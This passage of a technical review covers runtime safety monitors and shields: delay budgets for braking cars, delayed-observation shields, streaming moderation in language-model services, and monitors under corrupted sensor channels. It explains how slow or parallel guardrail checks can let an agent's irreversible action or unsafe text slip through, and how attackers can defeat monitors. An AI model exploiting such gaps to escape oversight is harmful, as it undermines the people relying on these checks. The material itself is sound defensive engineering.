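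Different faults lengthen different stages. An overheated processor slows computing, dropped camera frames delay sensing, and worn brakes slow actuation. A monitor can therefore start acting too late even though the monitor itself has not changed.

Average delays are also a poor guide. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a production system that screens the inputs and outputs of software agents. Its median check takes 19 to 25 ms, depending on the load, but one check in ten takes at least 57 to 61 ms. A car's monitor with a similar spread of delays would take more than twice its typical time to check one hazard in ten.

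### The budget for one braking car

Let v be the car's speed, a its braking deceleration, d the gap when the hazard appears, and τ the total delay. During the delay the car travels vτ. It then needs v²/(2a) to stop. To avoid a collision, both distances have to fit into the gap:

vτ + v²/(2a) ≤ d

Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network...*, use the same two terms for the stopping distance. Solving for the delay gives the budget:

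τ ≤ d/v − v/(2a)

With v = 20 m/s, a = 8 m/s² and d = 40 m, braking takes 25 metres. That leaves 15 metres for the delay, or 0.75 seconds at 20 m/s. The monitor in the table takes 0.60 seconds, so the car stops 3 metres short of the van.

This assumes that the monitor reacts as soon as the van appears. A monitor that waits until the stopping margin has shrunk to 10 metres reacts a quarter of a second later, when the gap has closed from 40 metres to 35. That leaves half a second, less than the 0.60 seconds the system needs. At this speed, the trigger threshold would have to be at least 12 metres, the distance the car covers in 0.60 seconds.

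If the delay exceeds the budget, the car hits the van at a speed that follows from the same mechanics. When the brakes start to work, d − vτ metres remain, so the impact speed is

√(v² − 2a(d − vτ)) = √(320τ − 240) m/s

The car hits the van at 1.8 m/s if the delay is 0.76 seconds, 4 m/s if it is 0.80 seconds, and 8.9 m/s if it is 1 second. If the delay is 2 seconds, the car reaches the van before it starts to brake. The impact speed rises most steeply just past the limit, where the first 0.05 seconds of extra delay add 4 m/s and the next 0.05 seconds add 1.7 m/s.

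How abrupt the failure looks depends on the measure of harm. As the delay passes the limit, the number of collisions jumps from zero to one, but the energy of the impact, which is proportional to the square of the speed, rises linearly from zero. A car that brakes 10 ms too late dents a bumper and one that brakes a second too late may kill someone, but each counts as one collision.

The delay budget shrinks as speed rises because the car travels farther during the delay and also needs more distance to brake. At 22 m/s, the same gap allows only 0.44 seconds, so a 10% increase in speed cuts the budget by 41%. Lowering the speed increases the budget for the same reasons. On a wet road, where the same car needs 50 metres to stop, even a monitor with no delay could not prevent the collision.

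### One encounter and a whole fleet

A fleet's accident curve averages over many encounters, each with a step at its own delay budget. Suppose that the gap at which obstacles appear follows a normal distribution with a mean of 40 metres and a standard deviation of 5 metres, while speed and braking stay the same. A car then crashes whenever the gap is shorter than 25 + 20τ metres, and the share of encounters that end in a collision is

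Φ((25 + 20τ − 40)/5) = Φ(4τ − 3)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations from the mean.

| Total delay | Gap needed | Encounters ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 25 m | 0.1% |
| 0.25 s | 30 m | 2.3% |
| 0.50 s | 35 m | 16% |
| 0.75 s | 40 m | 50% |
| 1.00 s | 45 m | 84% |

This curve has no jump, but its slope varies widely. The first quarter-second of delay adds about two percentage points, and the third quarter-second adds 34. An engineer who tested delays only up to 0.25 seconds might wrongly conclude that delay hardly matters.

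A delay limit calculated for the average encounter is also much too long. The monitor with a delay of 0.60 seconds had 0.15 seconds to spare when the van appeared at 40 metres, but across the fleet it would be too late in 27% of encounters. To keep collisions below 1%, the total delay would have to stay under 0.17 seconds.

The steepness of the fleet's curve depends on how much the gaps vary. With a standard deviation of 5 metres, the collision share rises from 2% to 98% over one second of added delay. If the standard deviation were 1 metre, as it might be for a shuttle that always passes the same blind corner, the same rise would take 0.2 seconds, so in practice the shuttle would fail abruptly.

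Variation in the delay also smooths the curve. If a monitor normally responds in time but stalls for a second in 2% of encounters, the car hits the van at 40 metres in those encounters. If stalls become twice as common, collisions do too.

An engineer can recover the steps behind a smooth curve by calculating each test encounter's delay budget and subtracting it from the delay. If the calculation is right, collisions caused by lateness will all lie above zero, so any collision below zero had another cause.

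### Building a shield for a known delay

A shield, the component that replaces a policy's unsafe actions with safe ones, normally assumes that it knows the current state. Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, showed how to build one that stays safe when its information is old. They fix a worst-case delay of δ time steps in advance and then proceed as follows:

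1. They model the situation as a game. The system chooses its actions, and its surroundings, such as other cars, try to force a collision.
2. For the game without delay, an algorithm finds every action in every state after which the system can still always avoid a collision.
3. The algorithm repeats this for a delay of one step, then two, and so on up to δ. The shield now knows only where everything was δ steps ago and which actions the system has committed to since. It permits a new action only if that action is safe wherever the surroundings may have moved in the meantime. If a state is hopeless at one delay, it is also hopeless at any longer delay, so the algorithm discards it before the next round.
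4. When the policy proposes a forbidden action, the shield substitutes a permitted one. It picks the action with the best average outcome over all the states that the system might be in.

Cano Córdoba and colleagues tried two ways of scoring an outcome. "Robustness" is the smallest number of steps to an unsafe state. "Controllability" is the longest delay, in steps, at which the system could still guarantee safety from a given state. In our example, the car 40 metres from the van can tolerate a delay of 0.75 seconds, which allows one whole step if each step lasts half a second.

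To measure the cost, they had a robot collect treasures on a grid while a simulated child chased it at random. These are the results of the robustness version, averaged over 100 plays of 2,000 steps each:

| Delay the shield allows for | Treasures collected | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 42.5 | 90.9 |
| 1 step | 34.3 | 107.5 |
| 2 steps | 31.5 | 114.1 |
| 3 steps | 26.8 | 122.0 |

With three steps of delay, the robot collected 37% fewer treasures and the shield intervened 34% more often, because the robot had to keep further away from the last place where it had seen the child. The controllability version did about equally well. The delay reduces only availability, because the shield is built to keep the robot safe at every delay in the table.

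The shield also takes longer to compute as the delay grows. For a car approaching a pedestrian crossing in CARLA, the algorithm took 0.8 seconds with no delay and 119 seconds with a delay of three steps, each representing half a second of driving. Engineers can compute the shield before the car sets off, but in the worst case the amount of computation grows exponentially with the delay.

In the driving tests, the shields prevented every collision by braking earlier as the delay grew. At an intersection, they switched on and off several times because the worst-case behaviour they guarded against often did not happen. In the pedestrian test, the car occasionally reached states in which the shield had no permitted action left, though it never collided. The researchers attribute these states to rounding in their model.

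The guarantee no longer holds once the real delay exceeds the assumed one. A shield built for a delay of two steps allows for every place the child could reach in two steps. If its information is three steps old, the child may be one square further on, in a place the shield treats as free. A collision is still not certain, because the child moves at random and rarely takes the worst possible path. The published tests match each shield to the delay it was built for, so they measure how much the guarantee reduces performance but not how fast safety declines without it.

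A designer can add a safety margin by assuming a longer delay than the system normally has. This makes the robot more cautious at every step, including the many steps on which its information arrives on time.

### Measurements with added delay

Weng and Yun found that performance collapsed when they delayed a driving policy's commands, though their experiment had no monitor. The policy was a neural network that turned camera images directly into steering, throttle and brake commands, and they delayed each new command before it took effect. They drove 12 runs in CARLA for each of several versions of the network. With delays of up to 100 ms, every version completed at least 11 of its 12 runs. With 200 ms, none completed more than one, and at least 83% of runs included a collision. Weng and Yun place the sharp drop in performance at around 150 ms.

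For delays of 100 ms and above, the researchers also lengthened the interval between commands to match the delay, so at 200 ms the car received five new commands a second instead of ten. The less frequent commands may have caused some of the collapse. Twelve runs is a small sample, but a drop from 11 successes to one is too large to be chance.

Safety filters for a robot arm got worse much more slowly. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Relative-Velocity Steering for Safe Robotic Manipulator Teleoperation in Dynamic Environments*, simulated an arm carrying an object while a ball flew towards its gripper. Each filter could change the arm's velocity, but its information about the ball was up to 150 ms old. The table gives the share of 1,000 trials in which the ball hit the gripper:

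| What the filter does | No delay | 100 ms | 150 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a push away from the ball | 20.9% | 25.3% | 26.3% |
| Adjusts the command to satisfy a safety constraint | 23.8% | 27.7% | 28.1% |
| Slows the arm as the ball approaches | 28.2% | 28.9% | 28.3% |
| Predicts the ball's position and steers around it | 17.3% | 19.4% | 19.9% |

The increases at 150 ms range from almost nothing to 5.4 points, and chance could account for a point or two of each. The predictive filter shifts the ball forward along its estimated path to compensate for the delay. When Hu and colleagues turned the prediction off, collisions rose by 5.3 points instead of 2.6. Prediction gives no guarantee, because the filter assumes that the obstacle keeps its velocity, which suits a ball better than a pedestrian. A delay-resilient shield instead allows for every move the obstacle could make.

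The arm's safety margin shrank more than one would expect from the collision figures. With the predictive filter, the median closest distance between ball and gripper fell from 22 cm to 16 cm. An engineer who records this distance as well as collisions can therefore see the effect of a delay earlier.

In a shared-driving simulation by Xie and colleagues, warnings often came too late to prevent a crash. The car requested permission from a remote operator before merging or turning. The operator was a program that withheld permission, making the car brake, if it estimated the risk of collision at more than 30%. In the right-turn tests, when the program did not account for the delay, the car crashed in 81% of trials at a delay of 200 ms and in 97% at 400 ms. When the program calculated the risk for the moment its answer would take effect, the car crashed in 9% of trials at 200 ms and in 73% at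 400 ms.

Xie and colleagues also compared the risk the operator saw with the true risk. During a right turn, a 100 ms delay made the high-risk warning 0.29 seconds late, and a 200 ms delay made it 0.75 seconds late. At 300 ms or more, the displayed risk began to rise but did not reach 30% before the crash. Real operators would probably be even slower, since a person has to look at and understand the scene before responding.

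### Why the shapes differ

The robot arm's curve is shallow partly because the ball's flight time varied so much. The ball started about 1.5 metres away and flew at 0.5 to 3.5 metres per second, so it took 0.4 to 3 seconds to arrive. A delay of 150 ms uses up a third of the shortest flight but only a twentieth of the longest, so most throws were far from the delay that would make them fail. The filters also failed in 17% to 28% of trials without any delay, and adding delay to those trials cannot produce new failures.

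Delay probably made little difference to the filter that slowed the arm because slowing rarely helped even when it was on time. Slowing down keeps an arm from running into something, but it doesn't move the arm out of the path of a ball. The filter's flat curve is no reason to prefer it, because it had the most collisions at every delay tested.

A likely cause of the collapse in Weng and Yun's experiment is that the car steered according to where it had been, overshot, and then overcorrected. Each late command produced part of the error that the next one had to fix. Stopping distance cannot explain the collapse, because another 100 ms at 10 metres per second adds only one metre. Weng and Yun similarly point out that stability margins shrink and tracking errors grow with delay. Such errors have much less time to build up when a filter steps in once to dodge a ball.

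Scoring whole routes makes the collapse look even sharper, because small increases in the chance of failure at each place compound over the route. Suppose a route contains 100 places where a late command could end the run. If the chance of failure at each place is 0.05%, the car completes 95% of its routes. If it rises to 3%, the car completes only 5%.

The warnings in shared driving failed abruptly because the operator acted only when a rising number crossed a fixed threshold. Increasing the delay from 100 ms to 200 ms postponed that crossing by almost half a second. At slightly longer delays, the crossing came after the crash, so there was no warning.

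Some curves are flat only because even the shortest delay tested was too long. In the merging scenario, the operator who ignored the delay let the car crash in every trial at 200, 300 and 400 ms. Either the threshold must lie below 200 ms or the merge was unsafe even without delay, so these results don't show that delay makes no difference.

### Holding an action or checking it afterwards

When a monitor's check is slow, designers can hold every action until the check finishes. This prevents unchecked actions from taking effect, but it delays every action, including the great majority that are safe. In a car, the monitor's delay adds to the policy's own. If each takes 80 ms, the total of 160 ms exceeds the delay at which Weng and Yun's car began to fail. A monitor that never misses a hazard or raises a false alarm could therefore still cause a crash.

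An action may also stop being safe while the check is running. Belter and Głąbowski (2026), in *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, warn that changing conditions in telecommunications networks can invalidate decisions a controller has already accepted. For the car, a 100 ms check approves an action for a gap of 40 metres, but the gap has shrunk to 38 metres when the action begins. The check therefore has to evaluate the action against the state in which it will start.

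The alternative is to let the action go ahead and check it afterwards. This adds no delay, but unsafe actions have an effect until the check catches them. Belter and Głąbowski describe mobile networks that restore an earlier configuration after performance has dropped. The delay in checking is tolerable there because the operator can undo the change, and the harm in the meantime is a period of poor service.

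Robots often cannot use either method. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, point out that no filter can undo physical harm, and that a slow safety check can make a correct decision useless. A fast-moving machine needs either a check that finishes within the delay budget or a pre-checked safe plan to follow while it waits.

### Language-model services

Services that run language models face the same choice, because most of them show an answer while the model is still generating it. Kavumba and colleagues write that a service can hold the response until moderation finishes, which makes the user wait, or show text before the decision, which leaves a period when users can see unsafe content.

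Cloud providers offer both scanning before sending and scanning in the background. According to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, Amazon's Bedrock service by default holds each piece of a response until the scan is complete. Customers can switch to a mode that sends each piece immediately and scans it in the background, but users may then see inappropriate text before the scan finishes. AWS does not support masking sensitive information in this mode, and a service can't mask text it has already sent. When Microsoft (2023) introduced a similar background mode, it limited the feature to approved customers with uses such as summarisation and code generation.

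Overlapping the check with the writing can avoid most of the wait. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, compared three schedules for a monitor that needs 36 ms per check. They replayed responses averaging 160 tokens (the word fragments that a model produces one at a time), divided into 16 chunks:

| Schedule | Added wait at 160 tokens per second | Added wait at 320 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
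| Check once, after the whole response | 36 ms | 36 ms |
| Stop writing after each chunk until the check returns | 576 ms | 576 ms |
| Check each chunk while the model writes the next | 36 ms | 102.5 ms |

With the overlapped schedule, the user sees only checked text, one chunk behind the model. At 160 tokens per second, a chunk takes 62.5 ms to write, so the 36 ms check finishes in time. At 320 tokens per second, a chunk takes only 31 ms, so the user has to wait briefly for each one. This wait begins at about 280 tokens per second, where writing and checking a chunk take equally long. If the monitor slowed down enough, the user would also have to wait, but the service would be no less safe.

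In the background mode, the same slowdown reduces safety, and the monitor can fall further and further behind. Kavumba and colleagues measured a monitor that takes 9.5 ms per token while the model it monitors takes 9.8 ms, a margin of only 3%. If the monitor slowed to 12 ms, it would have checked only about 817 tokens by the time the model had written 1,000. The lag begins once the monitor is even slightly slower than the model, and it grows for as long as the response continues. Paired with a larger model that takes 99 ms per token, the same monitor could become ten times slower and still keep up.

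A monitor may also need more text before it can recognise a problem. On 813 unsafe responses, the largest monitor from Kavumba and colleagues raised the alarm by the end of the sentence marked as unsafe in 92.6% of cases, raised it later in 2.5%, and never raised it in 4.9%. These figures don't include any computing lag, which would add to the delay. *PGuard* (2026) describes a monitor that saves computation by scoring the text only once every few tokens, which can delay an alarm slightly further.

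For simple rules, a service can release text piece by piece with no loss of protection. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) demonstrates a method that produces exactly the same output as a filter that waits for the whole response. The outputs match only when the policy is narrow and declared in advance, and, unlike a learned monitor, the method cannot recognise paraphrases or take context into account.

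The choice matters more when the model can act as well as write. In OpenAI's toolkit for building software agents, checks on the user's input run alongside the agent by default, so the agent may already have used tools by the time a check fails. To prevent lasting harm, the check has to finish before the agent's first irreversible action. Suppose the agent makes its first tool call after one second. A check that takes 0.4 seconds can stop the call, but if heavy traffic slows the check to 1.2 seconds, the agent will already have made it. The delay is harmless if the call was a web search, but not if it was a payment that can't be reversed.

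OpenAI recommends blocking checks when starting the agent is too costly or risky, and parallel ones when speed matters more than avoiding wasted work. Developers can also make the agent pause for a person's approval before a sensitive step, such as cancelling an order. An agent can therefore read and search while a slow check runs, and wait only before steps it could not reverse.

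## Noisy, missing and corrupted monitor inputs

A monitor that acts in time can still fail to prevent an accident if its readings are wrong. When a car is 40 metres from a broken-down van, rain may make the measured distance vary randomly around 40 metres. A misaligned camera may make every measurement 3 metres too long. A loose cable may drop some measurements, and an attacker may replace some with false ones. Taking more readings works well only against random errors, such as those caused by rain.

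### Repeated checks

Suppose the monitor misses the van in 10% of its checks and has time for three checks before the car must brake. If the misses are independent, all three checks fail in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of approaches. If low sun causes every miss and always makes all three checks fail together, the car hits the van in 10% of approaches.

Many monitors have both kinds of error. In the middle column of this table, 5% of vans are invisible to the monitor however often it looks, and random misses bring the total for a single check up to 10%:

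| Number of checks | Independent misses | Half of the misses persistent | All misses coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% | 10% |

The second check removes nearly all the harm that repetition can remove, and no number of further checks removes the persistent errors. An engineer who measured only the 10% miss rate and assumed that the checks fail independently would predict a miss rate of 0.1% for three checks, which is 50 times too low.

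An engineer can use the test logs to check whether the misses are independent, by counting how often a check that missed a hazard was followed by another miss. If this happened about 10% of the time, the same as the miss rate for a single check, the misses may well be independent. If it happened 90% of the time, and the third check depends on the second in the same way, all three checks fail in 8.1% of approaches (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9).

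Averaging measurements has the same limits. If random errors in the gap have a standard deviation of 3 metres, averaging nine independent readings reduces it to 1 metre, because the spread shrinks with the square root of the number of readings, but a 3-metre bias stays at 3 metres. Averaging also takes time. At 20 pictures a second, nine pictures take 0.4 seconds to collect, which is more than half of the 0.75 seconds the car can spare at 40 metres.

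Coinciding and independent misses also give different response curves. If all misses coincide, doubling the miss rate from 10% to 20% doubles the collisions. If three checks miss independently, the same change raises collisions from 0.1% to 0.8%, and a miss rate of 50% raises them to 12.5%. This second curve starts almost flat and then steepens without a jump, so a monitor can lose much of its accuracy before anyone notices more accidents.

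### Missing readings

Software can usually detect a missing reading, which is easier than detecting a wrong one, but the value it substitutes can be dangerously inaccurate. Suppose a car is approaching a stationary obstacle and its monitor keeps using the last measured gap of 40 metres for half a second. If the car travels 10 metres in that time, the true gap is 30 metres.

A safer monitor subtracts the distance the car may have travelled since the last reading. At 40 metres the stopping margin is 15 metres, so with a trigger threshold of 10 metres, the car brakes after a quarter of a second without data. Occasional random dropouts hardly matter under this rule. If the camera loses 10% of its pictures independently, the chance that any particular five in a row are missing is 1 in 100,000. A loose cable might also lose 10% of the pictures, but in stretches of a second at a time. Each stretch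 would make the car brake, so the loose cable would reduce availability much more than the random dropouts.

### Acting on a set of possible states

Subtracting the farthest the car may have travelled means acting on the worst of several possible states instead of one best guess. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield built on this principle for an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway. In the simulation, a small wheeled robot replaced the aircraft. A neural network estimated the robot's state from each camera image, choosing from 15 combinations of five positions across the taxiway and three headings. At each step the controller could steer the robot straight, left or right.

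An ordinary shield looks up the network's single answer and permits the actions that are safe in that state. If the answer is wrong, so are the permissions. The conformal shield works differently:

1. For each of the 15 states, the engineers calculate which actions would be safe if the aircraft were really there.
2. They run the network on held-out images whose true states they know, and adjust it to output a set of states instead of one. They make the sets just large enough to contain the true state for a chosen share of images, such as 95%. This adjustment is known as conformal prediction.
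3. While the aircraft is moving, the shield permits an action only if it is safe in every state in the current set.

If the set contains one state left of the centreline and one right of it, going straight may be the only action that is safe in both. Sometimes no action is safe in every state in the set, and the researchers then call the aircraft "stuck" and end the run. A real aircraft might take another picture, stop or alert a person, but they did not study that choice. Another picture helps only if its errors are independent of those in the last one.

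The 95% confidence level applies to each image, not to a whole trip. If the sets missed the true state independently in 5% of images, all 20 sets in a 20-step trip would contain it in only 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of trips. At 99.5% confidence, the figure is 90%. Both confidence levels also assume that the images resemble those used for calibration, and a dirty lens could break that assumption without any sign of a fault. Even a change in the policy could break it by taking the aircraft into different states.

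### Using probabilities and past readings

The conformal shield uses only the latest image and gives very unlikely states as much weight as likely ones. Scarbro and Mangal (2026) account for past readings and probabilities in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*. They use labelled data to calculate a range for how often the network gives each answer in each true state, with wider ranges where data are scarce. The shield then keeps a range for the probability of each state and updates it after every action and image. It permits an action only if the probability that the action is safe meets a chosen threshold, even in the worst case the ranges allow.

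Their paper works through an example with two states, which fits the taxiway well. Suppose that steering right is safe only if the aircraft is left of the centreline, and that the probability of this is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. The network outputs "left" with a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 when the aircraft is on the left, and 0.2 to 0.4 when it is on the right. It now outputs "left". By Bayes' rule, the lowest possible probability that the aircraft really is on the left is

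(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.54

and the highest is 0.87. A shield that requires 0.6 therefore blocks the turn. A shield that took the middle of every range would have calculated 0.73 and permitted it.

This caution makes the interval shield slower. On the taxiing task, it averaged 83 milliseconds per decision, compared with 9.4 microseconds for a shield that tracks a single probability for each state. It was too slow to run on the largest of Scarbro and Mangal's four test problems, which has 344 states.

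### Fewer failures and more stuck runs

Scarbro and Mangal also compared their shields with the conformal one on the taxiing task, using the camera data from the 2025 study. Each run lasted up to 20 steps. A run failed if the aircraft strayed or turned too far from the centreline, and it was safe only if the aircraft neither failed nor got stuck:

| Shield | Setting | Failed | Stuck | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
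| Conformal | 95% confidence | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Conformal | 99.5% confidence | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |
| Interval | Action must be at least 90% likely to be safe | 32% | 46% | 22% |
| Single probability per state | Action must be at least 95% likely to be safe | 47% | 15% | 38% |

Raising the conformal shield's confidence from 95% to 99.5% cut failures by 62.5 percentage points, but it also cut safe runs by 23 points, and all of these runs got stuck instead. The failure rate alone would show an 83% reduction in accidents, but not that the aircraft almost never finished its trip at 99.5%.

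The interval shield's results lie between these extremes. Its failure rate was 32% (95% confidence interval 23% to 42%), and the difference from the conformal shield at either setting is too large to be due to chance. It completed fewer runs than the shield with a single probability per state, but it also failed less often.

In their main taxiing experiment, Scarbro and Mangal used error data from a real taxiing network. With both set to 90%, the interval shield failed in 25.5% of runs, got stuck in 21.5% and was safe in 53%, while the single-probability shield failed in 36%, got stuck in 1% and was safe in 63%. A third shield, which used only the latest image and a single probability per state, changed most sharply with its setting. When it required a 95% probability of safety, it failed in 8.5% of runs and got stuck in all the rest. At 85% it never got stuck but failed in 64%, which shows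 how hard such thresholds can be to set.

The benefit of the extra caution depends on how much information the readings contain about the state. When the task was to balance a pole on a cart, the readings almost identified the state, and all the shields that could run were safe in at least 97% of runs. A grid with obstacles had 50 states but only three different readings. The interval shield's failure rate there was 5.5%, compared with 16% for the single-probability shield, but it got stuck in 80.5% of runs instead of 52.5%. Scarbro and Mangal point out that a shield can prevent overconfident actions but cannot recover information that the sensor never supplied.

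The guarantee is much weaker than the measured results, so it was of little use for predicting the failure rate. If every action has at least a 95% probability of being safe, the proven lower bound on the probability of staying safe for 20 steps is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. In the main taxiing experiment, at least 66% of runs at that setting avoided failure.

### A second check on labelled samples

Checking the results separately can also limit the harm from noisy readings. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) does this with a two-layer system, Drift2Act, for image classifiers whose inputs change over time, for example because tissue images start to arrive from a different hospital.

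The first layer monitors signals such as how much recent images differ from earlier ones and how uncertain the classifier has become. Most of these signals can be computed without labels (the correct answers for particular images). The layer uses them to estimate what kind of change has occurred and to choose a response, such as recalibrating the classifier or requesting labels.

The second layer, which the researchers call a risk certificate, estimates the classifier's actual error rate. It picks recent images at random, obtains their labels and calculates an upper limit on the error rate across all recent images:

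upper limit = error rate in the sample + √( ln(π²n² / 6δ) / 2n )

Here n is the number of labels and δ is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. The square root is a safety margin that shrinks as labels accumulate. If the upper limit is above 20%, the system stops answering automatically, hands cases to a person, and then schedules retraining or a return to an earlier version of the classifier. With δ = 0.05 and 400 labels, of which the classifier got 5% wrong, the upper limit is 5% + 13.9%, or 18.9%, so the classifier keeps running. The full method needs more labels than this because it makes δ smaller at every step so that the guarantee covers the whole period.

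When Lamaakal and colleagues added noise to the monitoring signals, performance declined only a little. As the noise level rose from 0 to 0.75, safety violations (time steps at which the running system's error rate exceeds 20%) rose from 0 to 2. The total cost rose from 24.6 to 27.3, and the false intervention rate rose from 0.10 to 0.18.

The certificate is probably the main reason violations stayed so low. Noise in the first layer can make the system choose the wrong repair or intervene unnecessarily, which explains the higher cost. But whether the classifier is allowed to keep answering depends on the labelled sample, and noise in the monitoring signals does not change the labels. On the stream of hospital images without added noise, adding the certificate to the same controller cut violations from 7 to 0 and raised its cost from 18.7 to 24.6. A system that only raised alarms had 46 violations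 on the hospital stream. On a stream that switched between photographs, sketches and other styles, the certificate cut violations from 11 to 1.

These figures are better for ranking the methods than for predicting accident rates. Lamaakal and colleagues define recovery time as the number of steps until the error rate falls back below 20%. A system with no violations should therefore have a recovery time of zero, but they report 62 steps for the certified controller on the hospital stream. The reported costs also look too low. They assign a cost of 1 unit to each step of adapting the classifier, yet the system that adapted at every step had a total cost of only 58 on a stream that must have lasted at least 210 steps.

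### When the second check is degraded too

The effect of a degraded certificate depends on whether labels are missing or misleading. If labels arrive late, the sample is smaller and the safety margin grows. With 200 labels instead of 400, the upper limit in the example rises from 18.9% to 23.8%, and the system hands over to a person even though the classifier has not got worse. The system stays cautious but is less available.

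A biased sample is more dangerous. The guarantee requires the system to pick images at random from the recent period. Suppose reviewers skip difficult images, which make up a quarter of the total, and the classifier gets 85% of those wrong but only 5% of the others. The true error rate is 25%, but the rate in the reviewed sample is still 5%, so with 400 labels the certificate again gives an upper limit of 18.9% and the classifier keeps running. More labels would only bring the limit closer to 5%. The same happens if reviewers tend to accept the classifier's mistakes, because the classifier and the check then share a persistent error.

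The certificate is also always somewhat out of date. In the experiments, labels took 50 steps to arrive, so each certificate covered a period that had ended 50 steps earlier. After a sudden change, the certificate cannot respond for at least that long, and it then responds only gradually, as images from after the change fill the period it covers. Until then, the system depends on the noisy signals in the first layer.

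### Corrupted channels

Deliberate corruption has no stable error rate, so the engineer has to ask how many sources can give wrong readings before the monitor fails. Al-Eryani's *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* answers this for mobile networks, where a learned policy might balance traffic between cells (the areas that each transmitter serves). The monitor must hand control to a fallback before a cell overloads. Some of its measurements come from phones, which an attacker can own, and others from counters inside the base station.

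For example, if a car's three speedometers read 20, 20 and 35 metres per second, and at most one is wrong, the speed is 20. If there are only two, reading 20 and 35, either could be wrong. A car therefore needs three speedometers to tolerate one wrong one, and 2q + 1 to tolerate q wrong ones, so that at least one remains after any 2q are removed.

Al-Eryani's condition extends this to channels that measure different things. A channel is one stream of readings, such as the load reported by the phones in one cell. The monitor can tolerate q corrupted channels if the readings would still determine the system's state with any 2q channels removed.

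Formally, the system follows

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k) + w(k)

y(k) = C x(k) + v(k) + a(k)

where x(k) is the state at step k, here the load on each cell, u(k) is the control action and w(k) is a disturbance. The readings y(k) include noise v(k) and false additions a(k), which can be of any size but affect at most q channels. The matrix A describes how loads evolve and spread between cells, B describes the effect of the actions, and each row of C describes what one channel measures. The pair (A, C) is "observable" if a series of noise-free readings is enough to work out the state. It is "2q-sparse observable" if it remains observable after deleting any 2q rows of C.

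Al-Eryani proves that this condition is necessary and sufficient for a monitor that leaves the policy in control until the state crosses the trigger threshold. The proof assumes that there is no measurement noise or reaction delay, and that the policy can drive the system into the states that the readings do not reveal.

Missing channels do less damage than corrupted ones. If the monitor can detect which channels are missing, it can use the rest, so a system that tolerates q corrupted channels can tolerate 2q missing ones. For example, a monitor with three speedometers can still determine the speed if two go blank or if one is wrong. A health check that marks wrong readings as missing is therefore useful even if it can't correct them.

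### Why the failure is a discontinuity

While the condition holds and there is no noise, corruption causes no error in the monitor's estimate, however wrong the false readings are. With one corrupted channel too many, a safe state and an unsafe state can both fit the same readings. A better detection algorithm, a faster computer or more training data would not help the monitor tell them apart, because the readings are the same for both. The two states can also be arbitrarily far apart. The response curve, plotted against the number of corrupted channels, is therefore flat up to q and can then jump to complete failure.

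Random faults would smooth out this step. If each of three speedometers is wrong independently 10% of the time, at least two are wrong 2.8% of the time, and this rate rises smoothly as the speedometers get less reliable. But an attacker who can corrupt two speedometers does so when wrong readings cause the most harm.

The threshold depends on what the monitor must work out. Al-Eryani's example network has six cells in a ring and eight channels, six from phones and two from base-station counters. It tolerates one corrupted channel if the monitor must work out the load on every cell, two if the safety rule concerns only one particular cell, and three if the rule concerns only the total load. Across 32 simulated networks, stating the rule in terms of total load raised the number of corrupted channels tolerated in 78% of cases, but it made no difference in networks whose cells formed a one-way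 chain.

Adding trustworthy channels can raise the threshold much further. The example network tolerates one corrupted phone channel with two base-station counters, but tolerates corruption of all six with three well-placed counters, because the monitor can then determine the state from the counters alone. The best positions for the counters are hard to guess. On this network, two counters in neighbouring cells worked better than two on opposite sides of the ring.

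Checking the condition on a model fitted to data can also overstate the tolerance. Al-Eryani fitted the example network's model to 400 samples, with an error of only 0.14% in the matrix A. A strict yes-or-no test of observability then gave a tolerance of three channels, when the true number was one. The fitted model contained tiny differences between states, absent from the real network, that the test counted as visible. Requiring the differences to exceed a minimum size gave the correct tolerance of one.

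### Five monitors and one attack

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* compares five monitors against the same simulated attack, on a network where the condition fails. Loads are scaled so that a cell is overloaded at 1. The monitors differ in what they do when several states fit the readings:

| Monitor | Highest load | Fallback starts | Stayed safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-open: uses one of the possible states, in the worst case the one that suits the attacker | 52.9 | Never | No, overload at step 16 |
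| Least squares: uses the state that fits all the readings best on average | 0.77 | Step 14 | Yes |
| Fail-closed: starts the fallback when the possible states disagree | 0.23 | Step 5 | Yes |
| Set-valued: starts the fallback when any possible state crosses the threshold | 0.58 | Step 13 | Yes |
| Set-valued, but using old states | 18.5 | Step 18 | No, overload at step 16 |

The fail-open monitor never intervened in 30 steps. When the network became overloaded, the monitor underestimated the load by a factor of 65, and its estimate was still falling.

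The fail-closed monitor was safe but intervened eight steps earlier than the set-valued one. At step 5 the possible states already differed, but none was dangerous. The set-valued monitor intervened only once at least one was dangerous. It still kept the network safe because the true state is always one of the possible states, so the highest possible load is never lower than the true load.

The least-squares monitor also stayed safe, but this is weak evidence in its favour. The false readings lowered its estimate without hiding the danger completely, which a different attack might do. Al-Eryani describes the least-squares monitor as current practice and advises against it. The set-valued monitor's result is more convincing because a proof supports it.

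The last row shows how a correct method can fail because of delay. The monitor needs several readings to work out the possible states, and these are the states at the start of that period. The successful version calculated how each possible state would have developed since then. The other version compared the old states with the threshold and started the fallback two steps after the overload.

### What the set-valued monitor gives up

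A set-valued monitor stays safe even when the observability condition fails, provided that no more than q channels are corrupted, the noise stays within a known bound, the model is right and the fallback works. What it can lose is availability. Al-Eryani proves that it never interrupts a well-behaved policy needlessly if and only if

γ ≥ 2v / (τ − τ₀)

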